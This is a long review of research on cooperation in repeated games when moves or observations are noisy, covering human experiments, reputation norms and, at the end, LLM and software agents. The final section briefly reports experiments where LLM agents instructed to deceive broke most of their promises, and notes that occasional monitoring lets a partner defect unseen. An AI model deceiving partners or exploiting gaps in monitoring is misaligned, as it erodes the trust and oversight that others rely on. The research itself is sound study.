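| **Public** | Always-cooperate 20%, always-defect 19%, two-tits-for-two-tats 16% | 48% |
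| **Private** | Always-defect 27%, Sum2 20%, Grim3 10% | 51% |

Two-tits-for-two-tats defects twice after two bad signals in a row. Grim3 is a more lenient version of grim trigger that defects permanently after three bad rounds in a row.

A Sum2 player keeps a running score of the partner's behaviour. The score starts at 0, rises by 1 after a good signal and falls by 1 after a bad one, but never goes above 2 or below −2. The player cooperates when the score is at least 0. A player whose score is 2 therefore keeps cooperating after one or two bad signals in a row and defects after a third.

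This strategy works well under private noise. A misreading lowers the score by 1 and the next good signal restores it, so misreadings don't accumulate as they do under cumulative reciprocity. But a partner can cheat regularly, because without errors, alternating between cooperation and defection never pushes the score below zero.

Pavlov also recovers from misreadings, but its estimated share in the private condition was zero. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the candidate strategies, so the estimates can't show whether anyone used it.

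### Retaliation when signals get worse

Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, tested how people respond to the accuracy of private signals about their partner's moves. They recruited 224 people in Tokyo. The signals were correct 90 per cent of the time for half of them and 70 per cent for the other half. Players earned 60 points each if both cooperated and 15 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 70 and the partner 5. These payoffs depended on the true moves, but players couldn't use them to check their signals. After each round, the game continued with probability 29/30.

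Kayaba and colleagues measure retaliation as the drop in the probability of cooperating after a bad signal compared with a good one. In a belief-free equilibrium with a one-round memory, this drop has to equal

c/(δb(1 − 2e)).

Here c is 10 and b is 55.

| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation, all rounds** | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| **Cooperation after a good signal** | 92.4% | 72.6% |
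| **Cooperation after a bad signal** | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| **Retaliation, observed** | 0.365 | 0.289 |
| **Retaliation, predicted** | 0.235 | 0.470 |

Retaliation was predicted to be twice as strong with the less accurate signals, but it was slightly weaker. The size of the difference depends on how the average is calculated. If each person counts equally, retaliation was 0.297 with accurate signals and 0.247 with inaccurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against the predicted increase is much stronger than the evidence for a decrease.

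That is closer to Barton's prediction of more leniency. People with worse signals distinguished less between good and bad signals, but they also cooperated less after both.

When signals were inaccurate, players retaliated too little to make cooperation profitable. A player who gave up 10 points by cooperating could expect the partner's response to bring back about 6 in the next round, compared with about 15.5 when signals were accurate. Longer punishments would raise these returns, but Kayaba and colleagues estimate that only about one person in eight used them when signals were inaccurate. A selfish player would therefore probably have defected, yet people cooperated in 60 per cent of their moves, so they must have had other motives or misjudged the incentives.

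The list of strategies in this study included many randomised forms of tit-for-tat, some of which also defect occasionally after a good signal. An estimated 53 per cent of people with accurate signals and 59 per cent of those with inaccurate ones used such a strategy, but only 13 and 5 per cent respectively used one that retaliated about as strongly as predicted. In the New York experiment, tit-for-tat and its variants were uncommon under private signals, but the candidate strategies included none that forgave at random, so some of the people classed as Sum2 players may have been randomising their responses.

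### Seeing what the partner meant to do

Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied implementation errors in a repeated donation game with a continuation probability of 7/8 and a benefit of either 1.5 or 4 times the cost. One move in eight came out as its opposite, and both players saw the result. In one condition, they also saw what their partner had intended. The table shows cooperation in the last four games.

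| | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | Benefit 4 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No errors** | 49% | 78% |
| **Errors, intentions visible** | 60% | 75% |
| **Errors, intentions hidden** | 32% | 59% |

When people could see their partners' intentions, they cooperated about as much as they did without errors. If a partner's intention and actual move differed, people's next move matched the intention 82 per cent of the time. People also used simpler strategies when intentions were visible, with 74 and 81 per cent of the cooperative strategies needing a memory of one round or less, compared with 43 per cent when intentions were hidden. Rand and colleagues infer that people use longer memories partly to work out what a partner intended.

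Some people still reacted to accidents. At the lower benefit, about 15 per cent used a strategy that counted accidental defections against the partner. At the higher benefit, about 19 per cent forgave a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by accident.

The groups with hidden intentions and one of the groups without errors came from an earlier study, so part of the effect could reflect differences in the participants or the sessions. An effect this large at both benefit levels is unlikely to come from those differences alone.

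Outside a laboratory, a player can usually learn what a partner intended only from what the partner says. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people tell their partners which move they had intended, truthfully or not. Most messages were honest, although most people lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were low.

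Talking can also turn private signals into shared ones. Dvorak and Fehrler repeated the comparison of perfect, public and private signals, and let some pairs chat before the game and others before every round. Chat before the game produced high cooperation at the start, but it then declined under either kind of noise. Cooperation remained stable only when people could talk before every round. Many people with private signals reported them truthfully, which gave the pair something like the common record that a perception error destroys.

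Better shared evidence doesn't always increase cooperation, because people may use it to punish. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave both players the same two public signals, each wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one condition the two signals always agreed if the players had made the same move, so a cooperator who saw them differ knew that the partner had defected. In theory this makes full cooperation possible, while with independent signals no cooperative equilibrium based on the public record exists. More than half the participants understood what differing signals meant and acted on it, mostly by defecting for the rest of the game. Cooperation was no higher than with independent signals, where people couldn't be sure that the partner had defected and more often kept cooperating after a bad signal.

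### No direct comparison of the two errors

No published experiment appears to compare implementation errors with perception errors directly. Aoyagi and colleagues vary whether the noise is shared or private, but the noise never changes anyone's move. In the experiments by Rand and colleagues, noise does change people's moves, but both players always see the result.

The studies used very similar games, but combining their results gives only tentative evidence that perception errors do more harm than implementation errors. When the benefit was about four times the cost, people cooperated 59 per cent of the time under implementation errors with hidden intentions, 58 per cent with public signals and 46 per cent with private ones.

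However, each study also has a condition in which players see their partner's true choice while chance affects their points. These two conditions are nearly the same, but people cooperated 75 per cent of the time in one and 46 per cent in the other. This gap between the laboratories is more than twice the apparent difference in cooperation between the two types of error.

The description of the noise may explain some of this gap. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people online to judge a bad outcome that followed a cooperative choice. Some read that an error had caused the outcome, and others that the choice had led to a lottery. On a scale from 1 to 7, the error group rated the outcome's intentionality at 2.3 and the lottery group rated it at 3.3. A direct test would therefore have to use the same wording, payoff rule and error rate in both conditions, and vary only whether chance changes the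 move or the partner's view of it.

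## Misperception in groups that cooperate by reputation

Participants in these experiments responded only to what their own partners did. In larger groups, people also consider how someone has treated others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity. A supplier who cheats one customer may lose the rest, and people help those with a good reputation even if they will never meet them again. Misperception can therefore affect more people, because an observer who misreads one act can turn against others who had no part in it.

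Most models use the donation game with changing partners. In each round, a randomly chosen donor decides whether to give up a payoff c so that a randomly chosen recipient gains b. Observers then judge the donor as good or bad, and later donors use that judgement to decide whether to help that player.

### Rules for judging a donor

An assessment rule assigns the donor a new reputation based on what the donor did and, usually, the recipient's reputation. The table gives four well-known rules. Under all of them, donors are supposed to help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

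| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Simple Standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |
| **Image Scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |

Under Stern Judging, a donor earns a good reputation by helping a good person or refusing a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Under Image Scoring, the recipient's reputation doesn't matter, so a donor who refuses to help a known cheat loses reputation for it. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that in later models, Image Scoring couldn't keep cooperation stable once donors sometimes failed to give help they intended.

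Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa then searched for rules that could cope with errors and found eight norms, now known as the "leading eight". These include Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Some of the others also depend on the donor's own previous reputation, as the standing rules of contrite tit-for-tat do.

### When everyone shares one reputation

In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one observer watches each act and tells everyone whether the person who acted is good. Everyone therefore always agrees about who is good, and if the observer misreads an act, they all hold the same false belief.

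Suppose that Bob helps someone but the observer mistakenly sees a refusal. Under Stern Judging, the next donor who meets Bob refuses to help him and keeps a good reputation, because everyone agrees that Bob is bad. Bob recovers his reputation the next time he is a donor. Members are donors and recipients equally often, so he loses one donation on average before then. If Bob had accidentally failed to help, two donations would be lost on average, including the one he failed to make, but neither error starts a cycle of retaliation.

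Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which norms are evolutionarily stable in this setting at any error rate. Let u be the chance that intended help fails, v the chance that the observer mistakes a refusal for help, and m the chance that the observer announces the wrong verdict. For Stern Judging, the condition has three parts:

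- A good name brings one extra offer of help on average before the player's next turn as donor. Since offers sometimes fail, it is worth (1 − u)b.
- Trying to help costs (1 − u)c on average.
- Trying to help a good person, compared with refusing, raises the chance of a good verdict by (1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − 2m).

Helping pays if the gain in reputation is worth more than the cost, which simplifies to

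b/c > 1/[(1 − u)(1 − v)(1 − 2m)].

With all three rates at 5 per cent, b must be at least 1.23 times c. Implementation errors (u) and one-sided perception errors (v) enter the formula in the same way, so at equal rates they make cooperation equally hard to sustain. If observers misread acts in both directions at rate e, the factor 1 − v becomes 1 − 2e. With b = 3, c = 1 and no other errors, Stern Judging is then stable up to an error rate of one third, the same rate at which tit-for-tat stops deterring defection.

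Generous tit-for-tat also has a counterpart in reputation-based cooperation, a norm called Generous Scoring. Under this norm, a donor who refuses to help still receives a good reputation with probability 1 − c/(b(1 − 2m)). This formula is the same as the limit on forgiveness in the two-player game, except that m is the probability of a wrong verdict rather than a misread move.

An observer can also miss an act altogether. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) shows that missed acts don't change the conditions for stable cooperation. If observers see only half of all acts, each act is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts twice as long. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain, however, if donors sometimes can't find out the recipient's reputation. If they can learn it only half the time,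 b must be more than twice c.

More recent models extend this approach to other games. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), both players act at once and the observer's judgment depends on both moves, so the formula averages over the cases in which neither, one or both players slip. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) considers larger groups whose members help only if everyone in the group has a good reputation. Accidental defections and undeserved bad reputations again have very similar effects on stability. But once bad reputations are common, people have few chances to regain a good one, and the population can get stuck with mostly bad reputations.

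### When each observer keeps a private list

In most groups, people form their own opinions of each other instead of hearing a public verdict. Slips and misreadings then have different effects, even if they are equally likely to give any one observer the wrong impression. Two observers of the same act still see the same thing if donors slip 10 per cent of the time, but they see different things 18 per cent of the time if each independently misreads 10 per cent of acts.

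Disagreement is especially damaging under Stern Judging. A donor helps or refuses according to their own opinion of the recipient, but an observer approves only of helping recipients the observer considers good and refusing those the observer considers bad. So unless someone errs, observers think well of a donor exactly when they agree with the donor about the recipient.

The table follows one misreading among three people who all use Stern Judging and see every act.

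| Event | Alice's view of Bob, Charlie | Bob's view of Alice, Charlie | Charlie's view of Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| **Bob helps Charlie, but Alice sees a refusal** | bad, good | good, good | good, good |
| **Alice refuses to help Bob** | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| **Charlie refuses to help Alice** | bad, bad | bad, good | bad, good |

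Alice thinks Bob is bad, so she considers her refusal to help him justified. Charlie saw Bob help him, so he thinks Alice has wronged a good person. When Charlie then refuses to help Alice, Bob approves and Alice doesn't. Alice and Charlie now think badly of each other, even though Charlie didn't misread anything.

After that, accurate observation no longer helps. If Bob helps Charlie again and Alice sees it correctly, she counts it against Bob because she thinks Charlie is bad. As with two contrite players, each always believes their own conduct was justified.

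The outcome depends on who meets next. If Bob had been the next donor, he would have helped whomever he met, and Alice would have changed her mind about him. If all pairings are equally likely and nobody errs again, the three return to full agreement two times in three. Otherwise Alice, who made the mistake, is permanently cut off from the other two.

### The leading eight with private errors

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested all of the leading eight under these conditions. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and everyone else had a 90 per cent chance of learning it. Each person who learned of an act misread it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

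Hilbe and colleagues first simulated groups of 90 people, with equal numbers of followers of the norm, unconditional cooperators and permanent defectors. The third and fourth columns below show how often followers thought well of each other and of the defectors. They then let the same three strategies compete in an evolving population of 50, with b = 5 and c = 1. The last column shows how often the population followed the norm.

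| Norm | Can a good person help a bad one and stay good? | Followers thought good | Defectors thought good | Share of time in evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1 (Standing)** | yes | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| **L2 (Consistent Standing)** | no | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| **L3 (Simple Standing)** | yes | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| **L4** | yes | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| **L5** | no | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| **L6 (Stern Judging)** | no | 50% | 50% | 0% |
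| **L7 (Staying)** | yes | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| **L8 (Judging)** | no | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Stern Judging, one of the most successful norms when reputations are public, did no better than chance at distinguishing its followers from defectors. Followers of a different norm, Judging, came to think everyone was bad and stopped helping, so its 50 per cent share involved no cooperation.

The second column explains much of the difference in how followers saw each other. If donors are judged bad for helping a bad person, then anyone who helps a person wrongly judged bad is judged bad too. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* also finds that, under private judgement, successful norms must treat a good person's help to a bad person as good.

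But that leniency isn't enough. Under L3 to L6, a person with a bad reputation can earn a good one by refusing to help someone else with a bad reputation. Permanent defectors do this whenever they meet each other, which is why followers of these norms so often judged them to be good. These four norms almost disappeared from the evolving populations.

Consistent Standing did best in the evolutionary competition, but its followers often refused to help each other. Even in groups where everyone followed it and saw every act, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent. Its success depends on the narrow choice of competing norms, because some that differ from it in a single judgement can displace it.

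### How much people have to agree

The argument against punishing a misperceived defection also applies to groups. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Her reputation with Charlie depends on what Charlie thinks of Bob. If her opinion of Bob is independent of Charlie's, she can't use it to predict his, so she has no reason to act on it. She does best by helping either everyone or nobody.

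*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Generous Scoring comes closest, because people who follow it are indifferent between helping and refusing, but a population can drift away from it. The proof doesn't rule out stable mixtures of strategies. In the simulations in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017), people who helped selectively coexisted with people who helped everyone.

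Murase and Hilbe measure agreement as the probability that Charlie thinks Bob is good, given that Alice does. In their simulations, 100 people all saw every act and made the wrong judgement 2 per cent of the time. Agreement was about 98 per cent under Simple Standing but 50 per cent under Stern Judging, which is no better than chance, so watching the same events isn't always enough to keep opinions aligned.

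Even Simple Standing is stable only if b is between about one and two times c. When Alice thinks Bob is bad, Charlie thinks he is good about half the time. Alice loses c by helping Bob, but in those cases she protects her good reputation with Charlie, which is worth b. If b is more than 2c, she should therefore also help people she thinks are bad. A larger b can thus make cooperation unstable, whereas in the two-player game it makes cooperation easier to sustain.

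Gossip can align opinions. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model in which people copy each other's opinions between rounds of observation. An amount of gossip τ multiplies disagreement by e^(−τ), compared with independent opinions. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2 per cent of judgements wrong, their formulas show that Stern Judging becomes stable at τ of about 0.2, when people cooperate only 60 per cent of the time. At τ = 1 they cooperate 94 per cent of the time.

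### Forgiveness, scores and judging the recipient

Forgiveness helps much less in groups than between two players. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested two forms of forgiveness, sometimes judging a bad act as good and sometimes helping a person considered bad. Both increased cooperation in groups where everyone followed the same norm. But when the norms had to compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors, forgiveness generally made things worse. Only the Staying norm benefited, when its followers helped about 8 per cent of the people they would otherwise have refused.

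Generous tit-for-tat works between two players because nobody else has to approve of the forgiveness. In a group, if Alice forgives Bob and Charlie doesn't, they disagree about Bob just as they would if one of them had misread his action. Forgiving judgements therefore add to the disagreements they are meant to repair.

Cooperation survives misperception better when people keep score of each other's acts. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, each person rates everyone else from −5 to 5, adding a point for each good act and subtracting one for each bad act. Anyone with a score of at least 0 counts as good. A single misreading rarely changes whether someone counts as good, so people still agree about whom to help. (The Sum2 strategy, common in the New York experiment with private signals, works similarly.) With scores, populations followed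 Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying more than 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation stayed at around 85 per cent even when people misread a tenth of acts. L3 to L6 still failed, because scoring doesn't stop defectors from earning good reputations by refusing to help each other.

People can also infer opinions without gossip. In a study led by Yukari Jessica Tham, observers judge the recipient as well as the donor (Kobe University, 2026). Under the rule that worked particularly well, observers come to see a person who receives help as good and a person who is refused help as bad. Tham's team tested more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. All 61 included some judgement of the recipient.

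In the three-person example, Alice would think well of Bob again as soon as she saw Charlie help him. But if Alice refused to help Bob first, Charlie would conclude that Bob was bad, and both would think badly of him even though he had done nothing wrong. Tham warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion and bullying, but says that researchers have not yet established whether people form reputations this way.

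## AI agents that misobserve one another

In the models discussed so far, the theorist decides whether an error changes a move or only a player's perception of it. With AI agents, it depends on where the software fails and which agents find out about the failure.

### Where the errors arise

An agent usually carries out a decision by calling a software tool or sending a message. If the call fails and both agents see that it failed, that is an implementation error. But if the agent's log records a success while its partner receives nothing, their records differ, which has the same consequences as a perception error. An agent can also misread a message it receives, or misjudge what its partner did because it relies on a lossy summary or an incomplete log.

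Several recent studies use agents built on large language models (LLMs). In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), agents running on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 play a prisoner's dilemma in real time, choosing a strategy every second for a minute. When an agent learns of its partner's choice late, it may respond to a move the partner has already abandoned.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let one agent see the last two rounds of a game and its partner the last 80. When two Llama-4-Scout agents played a trust game this way, the one with the longer record cooperated 28 percentage points less often than the other. Both records were accurate, but the agents were responding to different histories.

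*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses language models that advise many clients and observe one another only through what those clients do. When clients change their behaviour, the models can tell that one of the models has broken an agreement, but not which one. They all see the same evidence, so this is closer to public monitoring than to a private misreading. The paper proves that the models can still approximately sustain cooperation by using random probes to identify the one responsible.

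### Waiting for more evidence

Programmers had worked on noisy games long before language models. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, describe the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), which learns a partner's regular behaviour and treats a departure from it as possible noise. It works as follows:

1. Start by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat.
2. Search through possible future moves for the one that pays best if the partner keeps following the assumed rules.
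3. If the partner breaks a rule that has held without exception, keep the rule for now and watch the next few moves.
4. If the same breach recurs several times within a short period, replace the rule with a probability estimated from the partner's recent moves. If those moves become regular again, restore a fixed rule.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs and a noise level of 10 per cent. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third with an average score of 408.0. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

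The two programs that ranked above DBS had help from other programs on their teams. Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and the winner, BWIN, defected against 19 teammates that cooperated with it. BWIN scored 433.8, but its team averaged only 379.9, less than any version of DBS scored. The DBS programs did not collude, though each played against eight closely related programs that also tolerated noise well.

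The noise in Au and Nau's game changes moves, but DBS should also cope with isolated misreadings, because it doesn't depend on the players agreeing about who defected first. If Alice uses DBS and misreads one of Bob's cooperative moves, she sees a single breach of his usual behaviour and keeps cooperating. If Bob plays tit-for-tat and misreads her, she tolerates his retaliation in the same way. The tournament did not test this, though, and a partner can pass off its defections as noise if they are rare enough.

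DBS also depends on its partner behaving consistently. That was a reasonable assumption in 2005, when most entrants followed fixed rules. It is less safe with language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can respond differently to the same history.

### Inferring what a partner values

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a program that tries to infer a partner's motives. Their Bayesian Reciprocator values its own payoff, plus the partner's payoff multiplied by the probability that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

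U = R(own) + B × R(partner).

B is that probability, and it starts at 50 per cent, with the rest divided equally among the other types the partner might be. After each move, the program multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have made the move, then rescales the results to add up to one. It allows for action errors at rate ε by assuming that a type makes its preferred move with probability 1 − ε, and each other move with probability ε divided by the number of available moves.

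Suppose that Bob uses this program and Alice can pay 1 point to give him 3. She might be a reciprocator like him, an altruist who values both payoffs equally, or a selfish player. With ε at 2.5 per cent, the rule gives these probabilities, provided that Bob has done nothing to deserve a refusal:

| Alice's type | At the start | After one refusal | After one gift | After a gift, then a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
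| **Reciprocator** | 50% | 2.5% | 66.4% | 50% |
| **Altruist** | 25% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 25% |
| **Selfish** | 25% | 96.3% | 0.4% | 25% |

On his turn, Bob gives if 3B is greater than 1, that is, if B is above one third. He stops cooperating if Alice's first act is a refusal, but keeps cooperating if she gives first and then refuses. Unlike a generous tit-for-tat player, he forgives more errors after seeing more good conduct.

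Bob also must judge whether Alice had a good reason to refuse. In principle, he would need to model her beliefs about him, her beliefs about his beliefs, and so on. The program avoids this by assuming that both players saw the same events and know that they did. Bob can then use their common record to work out what Alice should believe.

That assumption holds for action errors, but it fails if Alice mistakes Bob's opening gift for a refusal. She thinks he is probably selfish and refuses to give in return. Bob knows that he gave, so he expects a reciprocator to give back, and he takes her refusal as evidence that she is selfish. Each now assigns the other a 2.5 per cent chance of being a reciprocator, and both stop giving. They disagree about whose refusal was justified, as two contrite players do after a misreading.

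Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of ten, with average benefits of 5 and average costs of 1. When pairs interacted nine times, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted selfish players at action error rates below 30 per cent. The cooperative rules they compared it with in the prisoner's dilemma, including generous tit-for-tat and Pavlov, failed once the rate exceeded 10 per cent.

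They tested perception errors only in a version where players met once and everyone watched every interaction. Cooperation survived action error rates above 20 per cent, but selfish players took over when the perception error rate reached 7.5 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the number of observers. If nine others each independently misread an act 7.5 per cent of the time, at least one misreads it about half the time. The result therefore resembles the problem of private reputations, and it doesn't show how many misreadings a pair could tolerate in a long relationship.

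A simpler calculation appears in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026). An agent that has seen k defections in h rounds compares two explanations: the partner meant to cooperate throughout, or it was hostile throughout. If q is the prior probability of the first explanation, the agent forgives as long as

k < ½[h + ln(q/(1 − q))/ln((1 − ε)/ε)].

With ten rounds, a 10 per cent error rate and q at 90 per cent, the limit is 5.5, so the agent forgives five defections. The formula separates friends from enemies but is poor at catching occasional cheats. A partner who deliberately defected in every third round would show fewer than four defections on average and would usually be forgiven. The algebra is the same if ε is the rate at which the agent misreads its partner, but the agent would still have to allow for the partner misreading the agent's own moves.

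### Checking a trusted partner less often

An agent can also reduce false alarms by checking less. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must give up some of their payoff to find out what a partner did. The paper notes that monitoring an AI agent can take substantial resources, since it may involve simulating the agent's code.

Their trust-based strategy begins as tit-for-tat and checks every move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the agent cooperates and checks only occasionally, with probability p in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the agent returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. The agent does not notice accidental defections in unchecked rounds, and Perret and colleagues find that this helps cooperation when agents sometimes make the wrong move.

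In their model, errors never affect observation, but the same policy would reduce misreadings. Suppose Alice misreads 5 per cent of the moves she checks. If she checks every round of steady cooperation, she sees a false defection once in 20 rounds on average. If she checks a tenth of the rounds, she sees one once in 200. This protection lasts only until the first false alarm, when she goes back to checking every round. The policy also lets a partner win her trust and then defect every round for about ten rounds, on average, before her first check.

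### Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments with language models have mostly introduced errors into agents' actions rather than their observations. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They turned these strategies into computer programs and ran games of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10 per cent chance of reversing each move. The table shows average payoffs per round when strategies written to be cooperative played each other.

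| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% implementation errors |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, basic prompt** | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| **ChatGPT-4o, asked to criticise and revise** | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| **ChatGPT-4o, real-world scenario** | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt** | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to criticise and revise** | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world scenario** | 2.64 | 2.51 |

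Two players who always meant to cooperate would average 2.89 with these errors, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25. Claude's strategies therefore did worse than tit-for-tat under two of the three prompts. They did much better when the prompt first described a situation such as a trade negotiation. Willis and colleagues suggest this helped the model recognise that apparent aggression might be accidental.

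Willis and colleagues also let the strategies compete in evolving populations that began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players. Errors often helped the aggressive players. With Claude's revised strategies, aggressive players took over 16 of 100 populations without errors and 37 with them. With ChatGPT-4o's basic strategies, they took over 14 and 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

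Agents that choose move by move can also discuss what happened. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had agents running on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model, play 30-round games in which 10 per cent of moves were reversed at random. Both agents saw the resulting moves. Among agents whose only special instruction was to maximise their payoff, the chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection was 9 per cent without messages and 22 per cent with them. The error rate was the same in both conditions, so the experiment measures the benefit of messages, not the harm done by errors.

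The agents had less information about their own implementation errors than a person would. The prompt listed past moves as moves the agent "chose", including any that had been randomly reversed. An agent's record therefore showed that it had defected, which is all contrite tit-for-tat requires, but not that the defection was an accident.

Messages might work differently after a misreading. If Bob cooperated but Alice saw a defection, his honest reply that he cooperated sounds to her like a lie. In the experiment, agents told to deceive their partners broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, so Alice would have some reason to doubt him. It would help more if she reported what she saw, as people did in the chat experiment with private signals.

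In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) came closer to altering observations. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in a repeated stag hunt. Each agent chooses Stag, which pays 4 points if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise, or Hare, which always pays 2. The agents moved in turn and read a shared transcript. The experimenters reversed every choice made by some of the agents, both in the transcript and when calculating payoffs.

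Groups of five that needed three Stags succeeded 97 per cent of the time when one agent's choices were reversed, and 12 per cent when four agents' choices were. Most of that fall came from the reversals, because the choices the agents originally made in the four-reversal groups would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time. The agents also responded to the transcript. When its share of Stags was 10 percentage points higher, they were about 5 points more likely to choose Stag. Because the reversals changed the payoffs as well as the transcript, the experiment can't isolate the effect of false information. Liu, Dalton and colleagues suggest that future work test a false transcript while letting the original moves take effect.

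Liu, Li and colleagues separated the record from the actual moves, though for a different purpose. They replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented mutual cooperation, and all five models tested then cooperated substantially more. This shows that a false history can change what agents do, but the false entries all made the past look better. An ordinary misreading can make the past look worse, and only one agent sees the false version.

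Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error, has studied uncertain observation more directly. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) finds that such uncertainty can sometimes help learners overcome a social dilemma but can also trap them in harmful cycles. The uncertainty in that paper is about the state of the environment, which need not include the partner's last move. On the theoretical side, *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) covers learners with private signals and limited memory.

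None of these experiments therefore shows what happens when one language-model agent privately mistakes its partner's cooperation for defection. An experimenter could easily test this by changing one entry in one agent's history, leaving every move and payoff intact, and comparing the result with a game in which the move itself was reversed.

### Shared records of actions

Software agents can often record their actions in a shared log, which gives them an advantage over governments and traders. The log is tamper-evident if each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, because anyone who has kept the latest code can then detect later changes to earlier entries.

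Such a log could make contrition work again after a misreading. Suppose Alice and Bob play contrite tit-for-tat, and Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation in round 2 for defection. If she checks the log before acting, she sees her error and nobody defects. If she checks it only after punishing him in round 3, she sees that her own defection was unprovoked, so she accepts Bob's punishment in round 4 and both cooperate in round 5. The misreading then leads to two defections, the same number as a slip causes. Checking first is most valuable when false alarms are common, as in the earlier example where only 16 per cent of apparent defections were real.

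For this to work, both agents must consult the log, and each must know that the other does. The entries must also be accurate when written, since tamper-evidence protects only against later changes. An agent that writes its own entries can record a delivery that never arrived, while a recipient that writes them can record its own misreading. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a related system in which recipients publicly report how donors treated them. When the reports are truthful, donors can follow the same conditional strategy they would use if everyone saw every act.

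An accurate log of actions doesn't show what the agents intended. In the stag hunt experiment, the transcript correctly showed the moves that took effect, but whenever the experimenters reversed a choice, they also had the model write a plausible reason for the new one. Other agents therefore saw the real action with a false explanation. Au and Nau doubt that any protocol can be guaranteed to identify which action was affected by noise when the agents don't fully trust each other. An apology doesn't prove that an action was unintended either, because an agent's later behaviour may not match it, as *From Apology to Action* (2026) points out.

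A log of moves is also not enough to determine which moves count as defections. An agent that chooses Hare may be letting the group down, or it may be responding sensibly to signs that the others will not choose Stag. Agents that agree on what every move was can still come into conflict if they assign blame by different rules, as a contrite player and a Pavlov player do. They need to agree on those rules in advance, including how long a punishment lasts and what ends it.

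A complete record can also make agents less forgiving. The agents in *The Memory Curse* all saw the same accurate record, except in tests with unequal or invented histories, yet showing them more of it reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they could see at least one past round. But GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when it saw two rounds and 21 per cent when it saw 80. Liu, Li and colleagues found that it mentioned trust and future cooperation less often in its reasoning as the record grew. For such a model, it may be better to keep the full log for settling disputes and show the agent only the last few rounds when it chooses a move.
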